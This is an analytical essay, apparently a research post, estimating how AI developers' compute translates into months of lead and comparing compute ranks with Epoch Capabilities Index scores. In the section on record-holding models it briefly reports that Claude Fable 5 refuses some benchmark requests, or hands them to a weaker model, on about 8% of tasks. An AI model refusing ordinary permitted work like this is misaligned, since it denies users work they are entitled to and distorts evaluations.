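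Anthropic's serving share seems to have fallen as its revenue grew. Downing puts the share at 44% in the first half of 2025, or about $1 billion. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion in those six months to $16.29 billion in the same period a year later, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). On these figures, the cost of serving fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents or less, while spending on everything else rose about fivefold. The prospectus supports the direction of this change. Total compute cost per dollar of revenue fell by 81% between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

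Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that depends this much on new models could probably shift compute from research to serving customers for a quarter, but after a year it would have little new to sell them.

### What remains of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates gave OpenAI 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million, a lead of 1.46. Half of OpenAI's fleet is about 870,000 H100e. If Anthropic gave two thirds of its fleet to research, it had about 793,000, and OpenAI's lead in research compute was only 1.1. The result depends heavily on Anthropic's share:

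| Anthropic's research share | Anthropic's research compute | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the same as OpenAI's | 595,000 H100e | 1.46 |
| 60%, from reports on 2025 | 714,000 H100e | 1.22 |
| Two thirds, close to Downing's lower bound for 2026 | 793,000 H100e | 1.10 |
| 73%, if everything except serving counts | 869,000 H100e | 1.00 |

One weakness of the calculation is that it applies a 2026 split to a December 2025 fleet, though this may matter less than it seems. If serving cost Anthropic $2.7 billion in all of 2025 and about $1 billion in the first half, it cost about $1.7 billion in the second half, or a third of the compute bill for those months. Anthropic may then have been giving two thirds to research by the end of the year, although this subtraction combines a leak with a journalist's estimate. OpenAI's half is also an average over 2025, and its split in December could have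 been different.

A larger problem is that serving customers can take a different share of compute than of spending, because Anthropic pays very different prices for different parts of its fleet. Epoch AI thinks it may be renting SpaceX's chips at a large premium. If serving takes 27% of the money and the chips used for it cost twice as much per H100e-hour as the research chips, it takes only 16% of the compute. If the research chips cost twice as much instead, serving takes 43%. The real price difference between the two uses is probably smaller, but nobody outside the company knows which chips are used for which.

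OpenAI's lead in total compute is also uncertain. Based on the power and spending figures, it had 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as Anthropic. If Anthropic used 60% to two thirds of its compute for research, OpenAI had about 1.05 to 1.5 times as much research compute. OpenAI was probably still ahead, but by much less than its investors would gather from the totals.

Google DeepMind may have been ahead of both. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute at about 900,000 H100e and DeepMind's on the order of 1 million. The DeepMind estimate is based on Google's spending on shared AI research and a guess that Google's own chips cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour. If half of that spending went to compute, it would pay for more than 1 million H100e, though Epoch AI thinks that figure may be too high. There is no comparable estimate for Meta or SpaceXAI.

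### Experiments and final training runs

Developers divide their research compute between experiments and the final training run, which produces the released model. According to earlier work by Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

Meta gives a rough idea of how much of a lab's compute one training run takes. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so a run on 32,000 H100s, like Llama 4 Behemoth's, would have used about an eighth of the lab's compute. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models but may never have used all of it for a single run.

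A developer with less compute can therefore match a rival's final run, but it has to give up experiments to do so. Suppose the leader has 1 million H100e for research, the follower has 500,000, and each uses 200,000 for a final run of the same length. That leaves the leader with 800,000 for experiments and the follower with 300,000. The leader has twice the follower's total research compute, but about 2.7 times as much for experiments. The more experiments the follower can skip because others have already published or leaked the results, the less this disadvantage matters.

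The size of a company's biggest training run is a poor guide to its research compute. The run may be large because the company has many chips, or because it devoted an unusually large share of them to one model.

### Why equal H100e can do unequal work

A chip's *utilisation* is the share of its peak arithmetic that it actually performs. Chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish or engineers fix faults, and Epoch AI's estimates do not account for this idle time. A small difference in utilisation can erase a small lead. OpenAI's research lead of 1.1 would disappear if its chips averaged 40% of their peak and Anthropic's averaged 44%.

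A mixed fleet of chips makes high utilisation harder because engineers have to adapt their programs to each kind. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The prospectus says building it took "years of significant investment". Anthropic has not published the utilisation it achieves with this software.

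The speed at which chips read from memory is a separate limit. When a model trains on existing text, a chip can process many tokens each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters again at each step, so they can spend much of their time waiting for data. AI 2027 accepts that processing speed is most relevant to training, but also calls it a strong proxy for inference.

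The proxy weakens when a model is too large for one group of closely linked chips. In such a group, called a *scale-up world*, chips exchange data so fast that for some purposes they work as one very large chip. Nvidia's H100s come in groups of eight, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least four such groups, and the slower links between them slow down every token. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack with over 13,000 gigabytes of memory, so the same model fits easily.

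Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, based an argument on this in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025). Developers had begun training models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, software checks the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, and a single attempt can run to many thousands of tokens. Adding more small groups of chips lets a developer run more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes as long. Nesov argued that if reinforcement learning came to use as much chip time as ordinary training, developers with large linked systems would have an advantage that chip counts don't capture.

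Nesov compared Anthropic's Project Rainier, which then had 400,000 Trainium2 chips, with the first phase of OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, which had 100,000 GB200 chips. The two sites had about the same peak arithmetic, so they were equal in H100e. But the GB200s came in linked racks of 72, while Nesov described Trainium2's linked groups as only a bit larger than the H100's. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs that each had only half an H100's speed, but it could link them in very large groups. Nesov concluded that in 2025 only Google and OpenAI clearly had leading amounts of compute in large linked systems, and he also forecast who would have enough in 2026.

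On this argument, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic looks larger. About 45% of Anthropic's H100e at the end of 2025 was probably Trainium2, which leaves some 650,000 H100e of other chips. About 63% of OpenAI's was Blackwell, or 1.1 million H100e. If only Blackwell and Anthropic's other chips were suitable for reinforcement learning on the largest models, OpenAI would have about 1.7 times as much usable compute as Anthropic, and more if many of Anthropic's other chips were H100s. That probably underestimates Trainium2, because Amazon also links it in groups of 64, with about 6,000 gigabytes of memory per group, enough for the 2-trillion-parameter model above. Developers can also use less closely linked chips for ordinary training and small experiments.

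Anthropic's later choices only partly support the argument. The company kept expanding its use of Trainium. Rainier grew to about 700,000 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it added another 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic also rented Colossus 1, where most of the chips are H100s and H200s in small groups. It is unlikely to have paid a premium for chips it considered nearly useless, though it may have wanted them mainly to serve customers. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's commitments to Google are now $111 billion, about the same as its $110 billion to Amazon. That could reflect a preference for TPUs, but chips were scarce that year, and Anthropic may simply have bought what it could get.

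Anthropic's models didn't suffer in any obvious way either. In late October 2026 Zvi judged its Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. A reader commenting on Nesov's post had drawn the strongest version of the argument, that a company without large linked systems has no chance at the frontier, however many GPUs it has. Opus 5.5 is at most weak evidence against that claim, because Anthropic had TPUs and Nesov thought it could plausibly get enough GB200 racks through Amazon.

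Testing this properly would require knowing which chips Anthropic used for each Claude model's reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses what hardware it used to train each model or how it split the work between suppliers, according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Anthropic may have done nearly all its large-scale reinforcement learning on TPUs and Nvidia racks and used Trainium for the rest of its work. If so, Nesov was right about the chips, and Anthropic had enough of the better-linked ones.

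## Converting a compute ratio into months of lead

OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, but Anthropic's compute was growing fast enough to reach OpenAI's December level within months. The *lead time* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and it depends on the follower's growth rate as much as on the ratio.

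### From a ratio to months

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the follower's compute grows g-fold each year. After t years the follower has g^t times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's starting level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

lead time in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, OpenAI's lead of 1.46 is worth 12 × 0.378 ÷ 1.386, or about 3.3 months. Other ratios and growth rates give these lead times in months:

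| Compute lead | Follower doubles yearly | Follower triples yearly | Follower quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.46 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 25.2 | 19.9 |

The formula doesn't include the leader's own growth rate. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their compute every year, Anthropic stays 3.3 months behind, even though the gap between their fleets grows from about 550,000 H100e to 2.2 million in the first year.

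The ratio and the growth rate have to be in the same unit. In gigawatts, OpenAI led 1.9 to 1.4, a ratio of 1.36. Its power also grew more slowly, roughly threefold a year against fourfold for H100e. At threefold growth, a ratio of 1.36 again gives a lead of 3.3 months. Combining the H100e ratio with the growth in power would give 4.1 months, a quarter too long.

Epoch AI's intervals allow a much wider range. Dividing the bottom of OpenAI's interval, 1.25 million H100e, by the top of Anthropic's, 1.72 million, gives a ratio of 0.73 and a lead of about minus 3 months, meaning that Anthropic was ahead. The opposite extremes give a ratio of 2.6 and a lead of about 8 months. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because each end requires two errors in opposite directions, each with a 5% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 400. Adding the squares of the logarithmic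 errors, as for the DeepMind estimate, gives a range of about minus 1 to plus 7 months.

Even that range is probably too wide, since the two estimates share some errors that cancel in the ratio. Power and spending together suggested a lead of 1.4 to 1.8 times, which equals 3 to 5 months if compute grows fourfold a year. The lead in research compute, between 1.05 and 1.5 times, equals two weeks to three and a half months if Anthropic's research compute also grows fourfold a year.

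### When a faster-growing follower draws level

A lead time of 3.3 months doesn't mean that Anthropic draws level in 3.3 months, because OpenAI keeps growing too. The *crossover time* is the time until the two are equal. If the leader's compute grows g_L-fold a year and the follower's g_F-fold, the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of g_F ÷ g_L each year, and it reaches 1 after

crossover time in years = ln(R) ÷ (ln(g_F) − ln(g_L))

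If the follower grows more slowly than the leader, the answer is negative and there is no crossover ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic would close OpenAI's 1.46-fold lead in capacity 1.3 years after the end of 2025, in spring 2027. But OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, about 2.2 times the $7.33 billion in Anthropic's prospectus, and a gap that size would take 2.7 years to close. Because the bills cover all of 2025, those years run from around the middle of 2025, so Anthropic would catch up in spring 2028.

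Both dates can be right, because Anthropic can match OpenAI's compute before it matches OpenAI's spending. If Anthropic kept paying about a fifth less per H100e-hour than OpenAI, as it seems to have done at the end of 2025, it would match OpenAI's compute while spending about a fifth less. The rest of the difference between the dates comes mostly from Anthropic's growth late in 2025.

The spring 2027 date is the less certain of the two because it applies growth in spending to a ratio of capacity, which works only if the price of compute changes at the same rate for both companies. Even then, a price change alters the lead in months, though not the crossover date. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, but rental prices rose in 2026. Fourfold growth in spending buys 5.2 times the compute if the historical trend holds, and 3.1 times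 if prices rise by 30%. OpenAI's 1.46-fold lead in compute equals 2.8 months in the first case and 4.0 months in the second.

A price rise that affects only the follower matters far more. For example, the expensive short-term capacity that Hindustan Times reported raised Anthropic's spending proportionally more than its compute. If Anthropic's average price rose 20% a year while OpenAI's stayed the same, Anthropic's compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year, and the crossover would come after 3.6 years instead of 1.3. If its average price rose by a third each year, Anthropic would never catch up.

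The result is so sensitive because the formula divides by the small difference between two growth rates. If OpenAI's compute grows threefold a year, Anthropic catches up in nine months at fivefold growth but needs two and a half years at 3.5-fold. New spending figures can also move the date by months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's rate would have been about $55 billion if its spending was rising steadily towards the $50 billion it planned for the whole year. Applying the same growth rates to these figures instead of the 2025 bills moves the crossover in spending about half a year earlier, to autumn 2027.

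### How better algorithms shorten the lead

A follower also benefits from better methods and data, which let it reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Multiplying a developer's physical compute by the gain from better algorithms gives its *effective compute*. If the compute requirement falls a-fold a year, the follower's effective compute grows by g × a, and the formula becomes

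lead time in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a 1.46-fold lead equals only 1.8 months. OpenAI's algorithms also improve in the meantime, but that doesn't affect the lead time because the follower's target is the level OpenAI has already reached.

Researchers disagree widely about *a*. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not *post-training*, which includes reinforcement learning.

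For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The team fitted these curves to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It then related capability to training compute:

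capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the four models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. With compute held constant, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained.

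The estimate rests on only twelve Llama models from three generations. The first two generations give values of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain why. Including statistical error, its range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9.

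MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the post is from its governance team. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and measures capability with the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each of several levels on that index, the author fitted a line through the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, to show how fast the requirement fell. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of each level gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

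The post distinguishes *catch-up* progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for lead time. A follower may learn from a rival's published methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*). DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which suits their purpose but probably makes their estimate too low for a follower that can use distillation. Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, agreed in a discussion of the MIRI post that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

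The high estimates also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published figures for pre-training from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of 10 for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It warns that developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to real work. An earlier statistical model also treated all companies' software as equally good at any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

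Some of the measured progress in algorithms may also depend on how much compute developers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, which today's language models use, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If methods like this explain most of the past gains, developers got more out of them each year by training larger models. A follower that already uses the same methods would then gain less from waiting, and the lead would be closer to the 3.3 months that compute alone gives. The paper estimates that progress was 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 operations, though its experiments stopped at 10^18.

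These disagreements affect lead time less than one might expect. The last column shows the lead time that a 1.46-fold compute advantage gives if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1× | 3.3 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23× | 2.1 months |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8 months |
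| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1.4 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1.2 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.1 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.8 months |

The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest estimate above 1, but the lead times differ by little more than a month. The true lead time for OpenAI and Anthropic is probably between one and two months, if their algorithms are equally good now.

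### Reading capability scores as months

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same statistical approach as Ho and colleagues, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (Epoch AI). The units are arbitrary, but the best score has risen steadily enough to convert a gap into time:

capability lead in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before. At 14 to 15 points a year, one point takes about 25 days, so the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) would be a gap of nearly five points. The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Machine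 Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At the index's yearly rate of increase, that two-point lead equals about 1.7 months. But Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. That three-point lead is harder to convert into months because coding scores may not rise at the same rate as the overall index.

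A gap of one or two points may also be noise. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for Google's lead runs from minus 0.3 to 5.1 points, or from slightly behind to more than four months ahead. More recent scores can be just as uncertain. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is nearly seven points wide, which is almost half a year of progress.

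The uncertainty is often greatest for the best models, because they get nearly everything right on the older tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simple model of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. If an AI model solves 50% of the hardest group, its index score is uncertain by about 0.75 points either way. If it solves 95%, the uncertainty is about 4 points, or more than three months, because a much stronger model would score only slightly higher. The post says its curves depend on very simplified assumptions. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model that allows direct comparisons between two models, which should help because models that take the same tests share some errors.

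Releases add another kind of noise, because the best score rises in jumps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three and a half months after o1 and beat it by 2.0 points. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini by 2.4 points only 16 days later. At 14 points a year, these gaps convert to 1.7 and 2.1 months of lead. The yearly rate gives a fair estimate of the gap between two companies' models over several releases, but it poorly predicts how long any single model will stay ahead.

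A 1.46x compute lead is probably too small to see in these scores. With k at 0.168, it adds 0.064 units of capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit corresponds to about 24 points. OpenAI's compute lead therefore corresponds to about 1.5 points, or between 1.1 and 1.8 depending on the Llama generation used. OpenAI could turn its whole compute lead into better models and its score could still be within a typical margin of error of Anthropic's.

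### Where the conversion goes wrong

Every conversion from compute to months assumes steady growth, shared algorithms, equal skill, and compute that goes to work at once.

Real fleets grow in steps. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained about 276,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of its fleet at the end of 2025. At fourfold yearly growth, that fleet would have taken almost two months to add as much. A lead measured just before the follower makes such a deal looks longer than it is, and one measured just after looks shorter. Over several years, assuming steady growth mostly makes leads look too short, because growth this fast must slow. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets yearly while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, and could then grow little faster than the world's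 supply. If a follower's growth slowed to a doubling each year, a compute ratio of 1.46 would equal a lead of 6.6 months on compute alone.

Companies also keep some of their methods secret. If the leader's algorithms are six months ahead and algorithms improve threefold a year, its compute lead of 1.46 becomes an effective lead of 2.5, worth 4.5 months instead of 1.8. If the follower's algorithms are about four months ahead, the leader has no effective lead. Assuming that both companies have the same algorithms can therefore overstate or understate the lead, but the company with more compute may have an advantage in finding new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small experiments. If that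 is still true, the assumption understates the leader's advantage.

Engineering skill has a similar effect, and outsiders can hardly separate it from the effect of algorithms. OpenAI's lead is 3.3 months on compute alone. It falls to 1.7 months if Anthropic's engineers get 20% more useful work out of each H100e than OpenAI's do, and rises to 4.9 if OpenAI's engineers have that advantage instead.

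Finally, a model depends on all the compute used to develop it over months of research, while a year-end chip count includes some chips that have barely been used. Anthropic's fleet grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025, so more of its compute was new in December. If both fleets grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.6 times as much compute as Anthropic over the whole year. At fourfold annual growth, that ratio converts to a lead of four months, compared with 3.3 months for the December ratio. Counting new chips as if they were already productive makes a fast-growing follower look closer than it is. If the leader's newest chips are idle, counting them makes its lead look longer than it is.

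Training and testing time cancels out only if it is the same for both companies. If the leader tests its model for two months longer than its rival before release, the public may never see a 1.8-month lead.

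## Checking compute rank against model quality

By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. If compute decides who builds the best models, the models these companies released over the next few months should rank in roughly the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to check this because it puts all their models on one scale and goes back to GPT-4 in March 2023.

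### Which company has held the top score

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. About half of them took the record from an older model by the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* therefore makes the contest between companies sound closer than it was by describing the lead as changing hands 17 times.

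The table below regroups the record by company, using Epoch AI's release dates and scores. The day counts are calculated from those dates. When two companies released record-breaking models on the same day, the higher score counts.

| Period | Company | Record models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 – 29 February 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February – 20 June 2024 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, then newer GPT-4 models | 112 |
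| 20 June – 12 September 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 – 25 March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| 25 March – 16 April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April – 18 November 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| 18 November – 11 December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 – 9 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |

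That makes eight times the lead has passed from one company to another. The scores published in June 2026 would add a ninth, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani reported those scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as it adds tests and models, and in its next table GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0.

From 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the record on 590 of 635 days, or 93%. Google held it on the other 45. (Another Epoch AI table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later, which would reduce Google's total to 39.) Since GPT-4's release, OpenAI has led on at least 942 of 1,183 days, or 80%.

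Many of these leads were tiny. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.9 and 155.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scored 155.1, just short of the record. But its score is 156.6 in a slightly older table from Epoch AI, which would have put Google in front for two weeks and added two more changes in which company led. The uncertainty intervals on all three scores are more than ten points wide.

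The record also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected partners. Epoch AI's table lists it without a score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) named it and GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, so Mythos Preview might well have taken the top score. If it had led from the beginning of April until 9 June, OpenAI's time in the lead would fall by 69 days, to 82% of the period. Fable 5, which Anthropic did release, is also hard to score because it refuses some requests or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one well-known index. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the combination customers get.

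Since June, OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed close together at the top of the ECI. By 17 November, the two highest-scoring models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI. The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, though some of that rise may come from re-estimation. Opus 4.5's score rose from 149.6 to 152 although the model had not changed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period in late October, when the blogger Zvi thought it "almost certainly no match" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

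Google has done better on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Its Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have led the index in the autumn until Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort, and that at the next effort level down the top models tie at 62.

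A model's ranking can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the model itself. In September, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in about a week. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 before the changes and 57 to 55 after the first revision, and the two tied at 53 after the second, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. At that score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A company whose model needs less computation per task can serve more customers with the same chips, but neither index includes this in its score.

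### Compute and scores side by side

The next table lists each company's compute at the end of 2025 and its best ECI score by 9 June 2026, using Epoch AI's June figures. The last column estimates how far behind OpenAI each company would be if compute were the only difference. As before, a compute lead of 1.46 converts to about 1.5 points.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 | Best model scored by 9 June 2026 | ECI | Points behind OpenAI | Points expected from compute |
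|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Meta | 996,000 H100e | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 4.2 |

The order fits surprisingly well with the claim that compute matters. Only Google and Anthropic are swapped between the two rankings. If compute were unrelated to quality, the rankings would agree at least this closely in 5 of 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. The three companies that have held the record since 2023 are also the three with the most compute at the end of 2025.

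Compute predicts the sizes of the quality gaps poorly. Meta and SpaceXAI were about three times as far behind as their compute would suggest, and Google trailed by six points with almost as much compute as OpenAI. The conversion from compute to quality may be too low, since it counts only the effect of training a given kind of model with more compute, not the gains from extra experiments. That could explain some of the gap for Meta and SpaceXAI, but not for Google, which probably had about as much research compute as OpenAI.

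An earlier comparison is worse for the claim. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024, Meta's lab had 248,000 H100e and Anthropic had 209,000. The best model Anthropic released in 2025 scored 149.6, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0. Anthropic probably had less compute, yet it led by 16.6 points, which is equivalent to 14 months of progress at the frontier.

Anthropic had been even further behind in compute when it first took the record. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 25,000 H100e running all year, and fewer at the higher prices of the time. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of that year. Even allowing for OpenAI's rapid growth, Anthropic probably had less than half as much compute as OpenAI when it built Claude 3 Opus.

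Model quality may also drive compute, because good models bring in the money that buys chips. Anthropic's fleet grew nearly sixfold in 2025, after the company had twice held the record. Its third place in compute at the end of that year is therefore partly a result of its good models, so we can't treat it simply as a cause of the next ones.

New compute may have helped OpenAI build a better model in GPT-6 Astra. Latent Space calls it OpenAI's first Stargate model, after the company's data-centre building programme, and reports that it beat Fable 5.1 on many tests. But on the ECI it led by just two points over a rival that started the year with less compute than OpenAI.

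### Why Google, Meta and SpaceXAI trailed Anthropic

Commentators have offered many reasons why Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Google did worse than Anthropic. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that five companies could afford to build leading models, but that these three were "not getting success for their money". It attributes this to dysfunction and leadership turnover at Meta, departures of key staff at xAI, and entanglement with older products at Google. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from a loop in which early success brings investment, customers and talented staff.

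**Google**'s position is the hardest to explain if compute is enough. Second Thoughts cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, and reports that engineers at DeepMind itself preferred Claude. This is evidence about coding tools more than about models in general, and the essay acknowledges that Google may be having more trouble with products than with models. On the ECI, Google was level with the leaders as late as February 2026. It fell six points behind by April because OpenAI released two stronger models while Google's best score did not change.

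Release dates therefore explain some of Google's gap. By November, Google had led another index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as continuing to accelerate its releases with Gemini 4 Neon. Google still had the same older products in the autumn, so entanglement with them does not easily explain why it was behind in the spring.

**Meta** went from 11 or 12 points behind the best model in April 2025, with Llama 4 Maverick, to about three points behind in April 2026, with Muse Spark. *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay for investors, recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired researchers on enormous pay packages between those dates. The compute of Meta's AI lab also quadrupled in 2025, so we can't tell whether the new researchers or the added compute caused the improvement.

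In the spring, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe Meta would ever produce a leading general model. TRT Haber reported that by September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points behind the two leaders and one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta still wasn't leading, but it was much closer than Second Thoughts' assessment implied.

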